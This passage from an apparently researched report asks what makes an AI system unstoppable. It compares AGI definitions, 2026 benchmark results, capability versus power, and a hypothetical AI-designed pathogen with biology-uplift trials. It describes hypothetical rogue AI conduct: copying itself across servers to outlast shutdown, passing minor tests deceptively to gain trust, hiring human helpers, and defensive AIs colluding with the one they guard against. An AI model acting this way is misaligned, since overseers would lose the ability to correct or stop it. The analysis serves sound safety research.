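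One reader objected that a point of no return depends on the means of intervening, giving the example of a falling ball and a net. A dropped ball speeds up by about 9.8 metres per second every second. If the net can stop a ball travelling at up to 19.6 metres per second, the last chance to stop it comes after two seconds, and if the net can handle 29.4 metres per second, it comes after three. We therefore can't use the point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy, because we have to know the net's strength to work out when that point comes.

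Kokotajlo replied that he had defined the point of no return relative to a "we" with some influence to lose. This answers the objection that he treated it as a plain fact about the world, but it also means that a campaigner and a head of government may have different points of no return. Prepotence avoids this problem because it is always defined relative to humanity as a whole. Kokotajlo also acknowledges in his post that influence might fade over several years, in which case any single date would be a simplification.

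### What an AI can secure whatever people do

An *effectivity function*, a concept from game theory, can make "could not stop" more exact by listing what a player or group of players can guarantee. Critch and Krueger don't use this concept, and the following application to AI is this report's reconstruction.

Treat the situation as a game between an AI system and humanity. A strategy is a complete plan, including how to respond to whatever the other side does. Let *a* stand for a strategy the AI could follow and *h* for a joint strategy that people could follow. Each pair of strategies leads to an outcome. If T is a set of outcomes, then:

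the AI can secure T if there is some *a* such that, for every *h*, the outcome of (*a*, *h*) is in T

The order matters, because one strategy has to work against everything people might do. Suppose an AI needs to seize one of two power stations, and people can guard only one. If the AI can see which one they are guarding, the plan "go to the other" always works. If people can see where the AI is heading and get there first, no plan is certain to work. As with the guard and the three doors, the result depends on what each side knows.

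In the table below, two imaginary AI systems decide how to use a large region of land. The Builder is good at only one thing, while the Generalist can do several. People can leave the systems alone, cut their power or block their roads.

| System and plan | People leave it alone | People cut the power | People block the roads | Single outcome secured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builder: build | data centres | data centres | data centres | data centres |
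| Builder: plant trees | forest | farmland | farmland | none |
| Generalist: build | data centres | data centres | data centres | data centres |
| Generalist: plant trees | forest | forest | forest | forest |
| Generalist: farm | farmland | farmland | farmland | farmland |

The Builder can produce a forest if nobody objects, but it can't secure one, because people can keep the land as farmland. The only single outcome it can secure is data centres, whereas the Generalist can secure any of the three.

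The Builder and the Generalist are equally hard to stop if both want data centres, but not if their goals change. If the Builder starts to want a forest, people regain some say over the land, but if the Generalist changes its goal, people get whatever it now wants. This test lets people choose their best response, whereas POWER averages over an agent's goals in an environment with fixed behaviour.

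T can contain more than one outcome, which is why redirecting a change isn't the same as stopping it. Suppose an AI can secure the set "data centres on the farmland or data centres in the desert", but neither outcome separately. People can then choose where the data centres go, but not whether to have them. Whether people have "stopped" the change depends on how we describe it, and we have to choose a description to state T.

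The table can also show the difference between "could not" and "would not". Suppose we add a column in which every country cuts the power, blocks the roads and seizes the system's chips on the same day, and that this always saves the farmland. The Builder can no longer secure data centres, so people *could* stop it. But suppose also that the countries would never agree to act together. If we include only the strategies that people would follow, we have to remove the new column, and the Builder can secure data centres again. We keep the column if we use the unanimity condition, but remove it if we use Kokotajlo's point of no return.

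The formula isn't a practical test, since nobody could list all the strategies open to humanity. It is also too strict, because an AI that would succeed 99 times out of 100 doesn't count as able to *secure* an outcome. We could require a high probability instead of a guarantee, but then we would have to choose a threshold.

### What stopping an AI depends on

People can't stop something they haven't noticed. Suppose an AI system starts as one copy and doubles in number every day, and people can shut down at most 1,000 copies in one coordinated operation. They have just under ten days to notice and act. Preparing well enough to shut down 10,000 copies would give them only a little over three more days. Noticing a week earlier would help as much as being able to shut down 128 times as many copies.

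Noticing a problem also involves recognising what it is. Critch and Krueger warn that developers may release a prepotent system by mistake because its behaviour hides what it can do. This could happen without any scheming by the system, because a selection process that rejects systems with obviously dangerous abilities may favour those whose dangerous abilities don't show. Governments might face a similar problem later. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise at RAND, an American research organisation, in which participants advised the US government on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the situation meant for national security as well as recommend a response. In a real attack, officials might lose days preparing to retaliate against a foreign government that wasn't involved.

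Once people know what they are dealing with, they need access to the machines it runs on. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres. A rogue AI could copy itself to every server it could access, so stopping it might require shutting down large parts of the internet. No single person or company owns the whole internet or has the authority to switch it off. Under the unanimity condition this wouldn't matter, because every server owner would cooperate. In practice, if the owner of one data centre refused, that might be enough to keep the system running.

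A system that relies on human labour is easier to stop. Data centres need electricity, repairs and new chips, all of which currently require human work. If everyone doing this work stopped, the machines would eventually fail. A system that still needs human workers can therefore be prepotent only if it can either do something irreversible before it breaks down or prevent the workers from stopping. The self-sustaining factory is an important example because it doesn't need these workers. Critch and Krueger also describe an economy in which autonomous corporations take over mining, oil drilling, forestry, finance and manufacturing. If these corporations could supply each other with everything they needed, people could not stop them by withholding labour or supplies.

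People trying to stop an AI could use other AI systems to do it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) describes three possible responses to a rogue AI that has spread around the world: specialised AI tools, a global internet shutdown, and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which is a burst of energy that can damage electronics over a wide area. If people's best strategy relies on other AI systems, they can stop the rogue one only as long as those systems follow instructions.

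Vermeer chose measures that, in principle, someone could carry out quickly and without other countries' agreement. They might therefore avoid the coordination problem, but they could do extreme damage. A pulse that disabled the rogue AI's computers could also disable hospitals and water pumps. The definition of prepotence doesn't specify how much damage stopping a system can do before people count as unable to stop it. People clearly could stop a system if switching it off would only make films slightly more expensive, but it would be odd to say they could if switching it off would kill everyone. If it would cause a famine, people might reasonably disagree about whether "could" is still the right word.

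The disagreement is easier to see if the outcomes include the harm people would suffer by stopping the AI. Suppose people can stop the data centres only by causing the collapse of civilisation. The AI can't secure data centres, but it can secure the set "data centres or collapse". Critch tells the Future of Life Institute that this kind of dependence is a major way an AI technology could become prepotent. People might create the dependence themselves by adopting one convenient service after another, without the system ever resisting them.

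People and machines can depend on each other, so whether people can stop the machines by withholding their work depends on who can last longer. Suppose the machines would fail after three months without human workers, and people have enough food and fuel to last a year without the machines. People can then win by waiting. If those times were reversed, people could still stop working, but it wouldn't help because they would run out of supplies first.

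## How does this differ from human-level AI, superintelligence and other definitions?

The better-known definitions of advanced AI set a threshold for how well a system does tasks, how far its intellect exceeds a person's, or how much it changes the economy. A system could cross any of these thresholds while its operators could still switch it off. The definitions also leave out factors such as people's stocks of food and fuel, which affect whether people could outlast a system that needs their labour, as well as how clever the system is.

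### Task skill

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is the most common of these terms. It usually means a system about as capable as a person across a wide range of tasks, but people disagree about which tasks and which person. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". If one company's AI systems did most office, laboratory and factory work better than people, they would meet this definition even if the company could stop all of them from a single control room.

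Economic value is also an awkward measure of what a system can do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, point out that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear price, and that a system creates economic value only once somebody uses it. A law against AI doctors would reduce a medical AI's earnings without making it worse at medicine. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered AGI to be AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, and object that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can be worth billions without being generally intelligent.

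In Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", Morris and colleagues sort systems by how many tasks they can do and how well. A Level 1 system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Level 2 ("Competent") begins at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Level 3 at the 90th and Level 4 at the 99th, while a Level 5 system outperforms everyone. An AI counts as *general* at a given level only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues think many existing definitions of AGI fit Level 2 best but OpenAI's fits Level 4, so a system could meet one of those definitions and still be two levels short of OpenAI's.

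Stockfish is at Level 5 on Google DeepMind's scheme, though only as a narrow system, and it is still easy to stop. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of ways to define AGI, explains that the scheme grades autonomy separately and doesn't require it for any level, so a general system at Level 5 could also be easy to stop. The paper also finds that the choice of benchmarks and any future revisions remain tied to Google DeepMind, which would therefore have a large say in whether its own systems qualify.

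Like the definition of powerful AI, the levels concern what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. But they don't come with a standard set of tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on them, finds that existing benchmarks don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. They divide thinking into ten areas, including reasoning, working memory and hearing, following a theory that psychologists derived from about a century of ability tests. Each area contributes up to 10% of a total score. In 2025 they scored GPT-4, a model from 2023, at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, because a system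 could score 90% and still be unable to store such memories.

The total score is also a poor guide to power. A system that can't process sound can score at most 90%, but that limitation wouldn't make it easier to stop. A score of 100% would only make a system the equal of one highly proficient adult. There are many millions of well-educated adults, and other people can stop any one of them. An AI with the same abilities might be harder to stop if it could run any number of copies of itself, but the score doesn't measure whether it can.

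"Self-Sustaining AI" is the closest to powerful AI among the related types that Hendrycks and colleagues list. It can operate indefinitely by itself, acquire resources and defend its existence, and they note that it could arrive before or after AGI. It isn't quite the same idea as powerful AI, because a system might be able to defend itself against a gang of thieves but not against a government.

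### Intellect and historical effect

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest. This is a much higher threshold than most definitions of AGI, but it is still a threshold for cognitive ability. A superintelligence could be on an isolated computer, doing nothing except answering questions about mathematics, and the definition doesn't settle whether people could keep it there. If Critch and Krueger are right that replicating fast enough could make an AI prepotent, then a system also doesn't have to be superintelligent to be unstoppable.

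Some people use a stricter definition of superintelligence, which requires a system to outperform all of human civilisation. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* points out that it isn't clear how to understand this, and that civilisation's abilities change over time. A machine that could out-think everyone alive in 1900 put together might not out-think everyone alive today, with their computers and extra century of science.

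Transformative AI is AI that changes history as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, so it is defined by its effects instead of its skills. Carlsmith avoids the term in his argument because he is trying to forecast a transformation of that size, and a definition that already assumes the transformation can't help predict it.

An AI can also be powerful without transforming anything, for example if a system that could take over the world is used only for proofreading. Even very general skills may not change society by themselves. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a technology that changes society must also keep improving, spread throughout the economy and lead to complementary inventions. Most of those conditions depend on what people do with the technology.

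### Combinations of properties

In *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that "human-level AI" is a confused idea. People differ enormously in how well they do any kind of mental work, so there is no single human level to reach. Intelligence also has many dimensions, and an AI will be far ahead of people on some, as pocket calculators have been at arithmetic for decades, while still behind on others.

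Aguirre instead defines AGI by three properties with the same initials. *Autonomy* is acting independently, *generality* is breadth of scope and adaptability, and *intelligence* is competence at cognitive tasks. A chess program has intelligence but no generality, and a chatbot may be general but need constant supervision. "Full" AGI has all three at or above the level of the best humans, a combination no single person has. Aguirre asks readers to imagine the ten most competent people they know of combined into one person who also speaks 100 languages and never gets tired.

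This definition is useful for deciding what to build. Aguirre recommends "Tool AI", which can be very capable as long as it doesn't have high levels of all three properties at once. For example, a highly intelligent medical system that can only read scans might save many lives without being able to run a hospital.

Autonomy is not the missing part of the definition of powerful AI, because a machine can work without supervision and still be easy to stop, as a washing machine is. Aguirre believes that full AGI would be uncontrollable, and asks how we could control something that we can neither understand nor predict. But people already control some things that they can't predict. They can switch off Stockfish, for example, even though nobody can predict its moves well enough to beat it. To show that full AGI is different, Aguirre needs a further argument about how it would resist.

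Carlsmith's APS systems and Amodei's powerful AI also combine several properties. For each definition, the last column of the table below gives a system that could meet it without being able to steer the world unstoppably.

| Definition | What it measures | Threshold | Could qualify without being powerful |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's AGI | Task skill | Highly autonomous and better than people at most economically valuable work | A workforce that its owner can switch off |
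| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Task skill | At least as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | A chatbot that acts only when someone asks it to |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Task skill | Equal to a well-educated adult in ten areas of thinking | A single copy on one computer |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Intellect | Far better than people in virtually every domain | An isolated system that only answers questions, unless it could talk its way out |
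| Transformative AI | Historical effect | Changes comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution | Critch's door-to-door seller of solar panels |
| APS system | Combination | Better than the best people at some tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power is for | A skilled hacker that defenders can contain |
| Aguirre's full AGI | Combination | Top human level or above in autonomy, generality and intelligence | A company manager that the company can still shut down |
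| Amodei's powerful AI | Combination | Exceptional skill, access to the internet and equipment, and millions of fast copies | A data centre full of geniuses whose operators control the electricity |

### APS systems

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith examines whether AI systems might seek power over people and end up with all of it. He uses "APS" for the properties a system would need for this to be a serious worry, which are advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

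Carlsmith defines *advanced capability* as outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power when done very well, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. A system without this capability might try to gain power and fail. Many smaller systems working together can count as one system if they almost fully automate the tasks. Carlsmith deliberately doesn't require AGI or superintelligence, because a system might be dangerous with only some human abilities. He admits that his threshold includes systems that wouldn't be very threatening even in large numbers. He knows of no capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubts that there is one.

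*Agentic planning* means planning towards objectives with a model of the world, which is roughly what we called agency earlier. Carlsmith requires it because his main reason to expect power-seeking is that power helps with almost any objective, and this applies only to something that pursues objectives. His standard example is a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco. The Go program AlphaGo also qualifies, since it looks ahead to choose its moves. A thermostat steers a little, but it doesn't qualify because it has no model of the house and makes no plans. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it wrote the plan to advance an objective of its own. The system doesn't need any particular means of action, so even one that can only answer questions could be an agentic planner.

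A system has *strategic awareness* if the models it uses for planning are good enough to predict what would follow from gaining or keeping power. Such a system could work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the Go board, so it could not plan to disable its off switch to win a game. In 2021 Carlsmith judged that self-driving cars lacked it too. In a later essay about when AI systems would seek power, Carlsmith wrote that AI agents already satisfied many of the conditions on agency and motivation.

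The planning requirement also separates the danger Carlsmith is interested in from ordinary accidents. Nuclear contamination spreads and is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. Carlsmith expects people to notice and correct most harm from systems that don't seek power, because those systems won't try to keep their power when somebody stops them.

A system can have all three APS properties and still fail to disempower humanity. APS systems appear in the first of the six steps in Carlsmith's argument, but power-seeking doesn't grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity until the fifth. He can therefore discuss systems that seek power and fail, perhaps because people catch them early or other systems get in their way. The definition of powerful AI covers only systems that could succeed. It describes what people fear better than "APS system" does, but it is less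 useful for asking how that might come about.

### Amodei's powerful AI

The first of the six properties in Amodei's definition is intelligence, and the other five concern what an AI model can do with it:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
2. It has every interface that a person working remotely would have, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, all with more skill than the most capable humans.
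3. It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and do it alone, asking for clarification when necessary, as a good employee would.
4. It has no body, but it can control tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. The copies can do unrelated tasks or work together on one, as people do.

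Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A million copies at ten times human speed could do ten million years' worth of thinking in a year, but he acknowledges that the physical world might slow them down. For example, a cell culture that takes three weeks to grow would still take three weeks, however fast they think.

The first and third properties describe capability, the second and fourth are mostly about affordances, and the fifth and sixth are about numbers and organisation. None of the six concerns whether people could stop the system. Amodei addresses that separately, when he discusses what could go wrong. He writes that if the country of geniuses chose to take over the world, it would have "a fairly good shot" at doing so, or at doing other things that the rest of the world "doesn't want and can't stop".

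He infers power from skills, access and numbers, and supports the inference by comparison with real countries. People worried that Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union might dominate the world, he argues, so it is reasonable to worry about a much cleverer country. But neither came to dominate the world, even with armies and factories, and the country of geniuses starts out on computers that other people own and could shut off.

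Amodei considers a similar counterargument, that the geniuses have no bodies. He replies that they could take over existing robots, such as self-driving cars, or design and build better ones. He also doubts that they would need robots, since people already do a great deal of work for others they have never met. This is a good answer to the objection about bodies but a weaker one to the objection about power stations, because the geniuses would have to hire their helpers, or copy themselves somewhere safer, before the operators found out what they were doing.

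He then says the key question is how likely the AI would be to choose such a course. That makes sense for someone who already accepts that it would have a good chance of succeeding, but other readers will want to spend longer on the earlier step, whether it could succeed.

### What the 2026 test results measure

Recent models have done extremely well on some tests of skill. The technology news outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that the research organisation Epoch AI had declared its hardest set of mathematics problems, FrontierMath Tier 4, saturated. This means the problems had become too easy for scores to distinguish the best models.

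By contrast, ARC-AGI-3 tests how well an AI system can work out both the rules and the aim of simple puzzle games by trying things, without instructions. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the test scores each level by dividing the number of actions a competent human beginner needed by the number the AI needed, then squares the result, up to a maximum of 100%. If the person took 10 actions, an AI that took 20 gets 25% and one that took 100 gets 1%. People with no prior knowledge solved all 135 of the test's environments, but every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out in 2026.

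A model may be excellent at research mathematics and poor at games that beginners can solve. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but its poor performance on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made up of such games, puzzled OpenAI.

OpenAI traced the low score to the *harness*, the software that passes information to a model and carries out the actions it chooses. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 7.8% with the official harness, which threw away its reasoning after each action. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also find the games difficult. OpenAI then used a harness that kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off,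 and the model scored 38.3%. OpenAI's title describes a tripling, but 38.3% is almost five times 7.8%, so OpenAI was probably using a different baseline.

The test's co-founder, François Chollet, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use but rules out harnesses built for the test, with good reason. The Decoder reports that, with a harness written for one environment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in that environment but zero in an unfamiliar one.

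GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did much better, but its score depended heavily on the setup. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports 62.7% on the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI. The results also don't settle whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition, which is about economically valuable work. At the end of October 2026, the news site EconoTimes noted that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's test of such work.

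Even a high score on unfamiliar puzzles may reflect practice at puzzles of that kind. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous official record. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model's gain over its predecessor was far smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, and that it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined the rules in a less familiar way. The developer of Witness thinks these results are consistent with training on data from similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

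For an argument about power, the most important feature of all these tests is that nobody tries to stop the AI. The rules of the games stay the same when the AI starts to win, and nobody intervenes while it solves a mathematics problem. Astra gained 37 percentage points from a change in how it could manage its memory. Freezing a system's bank account or disconnecting a cable could make at least as much difference to what it achieves in the world, but the tests don't include such interventions.

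### Does capability bring power?

MIRI and Bostrom hold that enough capability brings power. Bostrom lists six kinds of task at which a superintelligence might excel: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Each can give the system means it didn't start with. An AI that is good at programming but has no money can program for pay, then use its earnings to rent computers and hire people for physical work. On this view, withholding affordances from a sufficiently capable system only delays it, because it is good at acquiring them.

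People often support this view by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are stronger than we are, but we control their fate, apparently because we are more intelligent. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. A single human with no education or tools might well do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Much of our power comes from inherited culture and technology, so it isn't obvious how much of it comes from intelligence. People can also control many aspects of how they build AI, whereas chimpanzees had no influence over how humans evolved.

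The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), arguing that an AI's power depends on what institutions allow it to do. An AI might read X-rays better than any radiologist, but it won't treat patients until a regulator approves it, a hospital buys it and somebody agrees to pay for its use. They expect institutions to test a system on minor decisions before trusting it with major ones, so a system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to cause a disaster would probably fail at something minor first and not be given major decisions.

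This argument is strong for incompetent systems but less convincing for deceptive ones. Aguirre compares an AI that doesn't care about people to a high-functioning psychopath, who knows how others expect him to behave and can act accordingly for as long as it suits him. Such a system would pass the minor tests in order to reach the major decisions. In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre also explains why institutions might hand over power too quickly. Suppose a chief executive's competitors all use AI advisers that make faster and better decisions. If she insists on understanding each recommendation before acting on it, her company will fall behind, so before long her job consists of clicking "yes, go ahead". A military commander facing an enemy with AI-assisted command is under even more pressure.

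Some forms of power don't depend on an institution's decision to grant them. An institution can refuse access only to what it has secured, so a system that finds an unknown flaw in a bank's software doesn't need the bank's approval to exploit it.

The best reply for Narayanan and Kapoor is that institutions can get better at security, and will have AI to help them. Carlsmith makes this point without sharing all their views. When the first superintelligent system arrives, slightly weaker systems will already exist, and their owners may have used them to repair software, monitor newer models and look for weaknesses in the safeguards. Rival developers will also have strong systems. Carlsmith thinks it isn't clear how much advantage a superintelligence would have over large numbers of fast, easily copied systems that are only somewhat better than humans. If AI tools had already fixed nearly all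 the flaws in the world's software, even a superb hacker would find little to exploit.

Carlsmith still considers it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI capabilities increased extremely fast, because defenders would have little time to prepare. Carlsmith also thinks the situation would look dire if the AI systems used for defence joined forces with the one they were supposed to guard against, or stopped working for people.

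Each side is more convincing about some skills than about others. A skill seems likely to give a system power if the system can use it without anyone's agreement, as with hacking, or use it to get agreement, as with persuasion. Skill at surgery or at running a railway gives a system very little power until someone provides an operating theatre or a railway. A forecast that treats "capability" as one quantity will therefore overstate the risk from some systems and understate it from others with the same average score.

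Power that institutions have granted to AI can also be hard to take back. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre expects that if people keep delegating decisions to AI systems, they will one day be no more able to turn off the systems in charge than they are now to turn off the oil companies. Critch described this kind of dependence, so whether such systems counted as powerful would depend on how much stopping them would harm people.

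## Does a pathogen made on a protein printer count as powerful AI?

An AI system might also cause irreversible harm before any institution had given it power. In the second disaster described earlier, a person asked an AI system for a lethal pathogen and took the printout to a laboratory. Suppose instead that the person doesn't need a laboratory, because the system can send its design to a "protein printer" on their desk that makes the pathogen. The person releases it, and a pandemic kills a great many people, although the AI has only answered one request.

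Whether this AI fits the definition of powerful depends on what the AI, the pathogen and the person each did. Many readers will want to call it powerful because one of its answers changed the world more than most governments ever do.

### What the printer would have to make

A machine that only made proteins couldn't start a pandemic, because an ordinary protein doesn't copy itself. A toxic protein can poison the people it reaches, but somebody has to make more of it to poison more people. A pathogen that spreads needs a genome, the genetic instructions for making more of itself, and a virus also needs living cells to copy it.

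*The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the American National Academies, considers three design problems separately: designing molecules such as proteins and toxins, modifying an existing pathogen, and designing a new virus. An AI could be very good at designing molecules but very bad at designing a new virus.

No single device turns a request into a working pathogen. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise warns leading scientist* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 used a robotic laboratory to run 36,000 experiments, cutting the cost of making a particular protein by 40%. That laboratory may be the closest thing to the imaginary printer, but it made a protein, not a pathogen. In early 2026, Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* described bioengineering as still too complex, with too many separate steps, for robots to do all of it.

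The thought experiment is useful anyway, because a perfect printer removes every practical obstacle between the AI's answer and the disaster. If the AI still doesn't count as powerful, inadequate equipment can't be the reason.

### The two clauses, one at a time

A pathogen made on a protein printer could meet the second clause, that people could not stop it, more easily than the first. An outbreak grows as long as each infected person infects more than one other person on average, and a pathogen that spreads easily enough might keep that number above one whatever governments did.

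Critch and Krueger's unanimity condition makes the clause harder to meet. If everyone on Earth agreed to stay apart for long enough, many infections would run out of people to infect. But some people would still have to grow food and nurse the sick, and some infections persist in animals or in people who carry them for years. So even a united humanity could stop some pandemics but not others. This section assumes that the printed pathogen would cause one it couldn't stop.

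The AI still doesn't meet the first clause, because the person chose the outcome and the AI isn't steering toward it. It doesn't order a new printer if the first one jams, or design a way past a vaccine if doctors develop one. It would probably help the doctors if they asked.

The pathogen is a harder case because it often passes Flint's perturbation test, which is whether a system returns to the same state after a disturbance. If people eliminate the pathogen from one city, travellers can bring it back. If most people become immune, a mutant that can still infect them has an advantage and may take over. So a pathogen steers a little, as a tree does when it regrows its branches.

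But evolution favors variants of the pathogen that make more copies of themselves, even if they cause fewer of the deaths its maker wanted. A milder variant will outcompete a deadlier one if it spreads faster because the people who catch it keep going to work. Evolution also can't plan. A planner can accept a setback today for an expected gain next month, for example by holding back until hospitals have run out of beds, but a variant has to do well now to survive.

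Even if we consider the AI and the pathogen together, nothing in this scenario both aims at a pandemic and can overcome people's attempts to prevent it. An AI that has to find its design by experiment does steer, because it corrects course when an experiment fails. But it steers towards a good design, and anyone can end the search by cutting the power. The pathogen is unstoppable once released, but it doesn't aim at a pandemic.

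The earlier test of what an AI can *secure* leads to the same answer. To secure an outcome, an AI needs a single strategy that works whatever anyone does, including the person at the desk. If that person changes their mind and deletes the file, the AI can do nothing further.

Suppose we remove the person too. Engineers connect the AI to the printer and the printer to an air vent, and the system starts whenever a certain word arrives by email. This doomsday machine might kill more people than any powerful AI ever does. It still steers very badly, because if somebody seals the vent, it keeps pumping the pathogen into the seal.

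### A pathogen as one step in a plan

A planning agent could use the same biology very differently. Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* quotes a scenario Yudkowsky described in 2022, in which an AI gains access to the internet, orders biological materials from commercial firms by email, and bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI.

Noahpinion had earlier argued that language models can only talk, so they could destroy humanity only by persuading people to destroy themselves or by teaching them how, for example by educating bioterrorists. It calls this "not too different" from Yudkowsky's scenario. The physical steps may be similar, but arresting a terrorist who learned from an AI ends the plot, whereas an AI that hired a helper can hire another if the first is arrested.

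The table compares what would happen in the printer case with what a capable planning agent might do.

| Obstacle | The AI that answered a request | The pathogen | An agent with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier refuses an order | Does nothing | Doesn't exist yet | Tries another supplier or drops biology altogether |
| Doctors develop a vaccine | Does nothing, or helps them if they ask | Spreads less, unless a mutant happens to escape the vaccine | Turns to another means, such as attacking the power supply |
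| Survivors shut themselves away on an island | Does nothing | Stays where it has people to infect | Looks for a way to reach them |
| Operators switch off the AI | Stops | Carries on | Continues from a copy elsewhere, if it prepared one |

One way to judge whether an agent is powerful is to imagine taking the pathogen away from it. Without the pathogen, the AI in the printer case would have no effect on the world, whereas a powerful agent could still use money, hacking and persuasion.

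A pathogen may even be a poor choice for such an agent. If it needs human workers to run its power stations, a pandemic that kills them will eventually shut it down too. An agent that steered well would foresee this and wait until it had robots to replace them, or use another method. The AI in the printer case would hand over the design whether or not it had such robots, because nothing that happens afterwards matters to it.

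### How much help do people get from AI?

An AI that isn't powerful can be dangerous only if its answers help people do harm. *Uplift* is how much an AI system improves a person's chance of completing a task, compared with the other help available. Researchers usually measure it by comparing people given an AI system with people given only the internet.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had 57 biology novices work on difficult problems at a computer, in some cases for up to 13 hours. Novices with AI models from mid-2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet had attempted four of the eight sets of problems, and novices with AI beat them on three. The models often did better alone than when novices used them.

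None of that involved hands-on laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in a laboratory with 153 people who had very little lab experience. Of these, 77 could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. They worked for eight weeks, without instruction, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The models ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block some answers.

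Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. During the trial, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it grew more confident that it would have helped.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have more than doubled the chance of success, left it unchanged or reduced it. People with AI tended to get further through the steps, even when they didn't finish.

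The trial also did not test the whole job. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and the participants did the tasks separately rather than as one project, which made the trial easier than the real job. But the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and a determined person might learn to use it much better.

Models that did very well on computer-based tasks helped little at the bench. A common explanation is tacit knowledge, skill that people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) offers a second explanation. The research organisations SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 give more accurate advice.

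If so, the trial's result may go out of date quickly, because a better model can avoid errors about which materials to use, though it can't improve a beginner's manual skill.

The newer evidence concerns what models know rather than what people can do with them, so it doesn't settle how much difference this makes. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, tests how well AI agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Without one, claims that uplift is still small are as hard to support as claims that it is now large.

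AI can also help with the design. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes how researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to compose complete genomes, 16 of which became working bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* adds that the new viruses are more than 90% similar to existing ones. So AI can now write a working viral genome, at least for a simple virus that stays close to a natural model and doesn't infect people. Common Dreams quotes two researchers who worry that the ability to compose viral genomes with AI now exists but "the governance to safely steer it does not."

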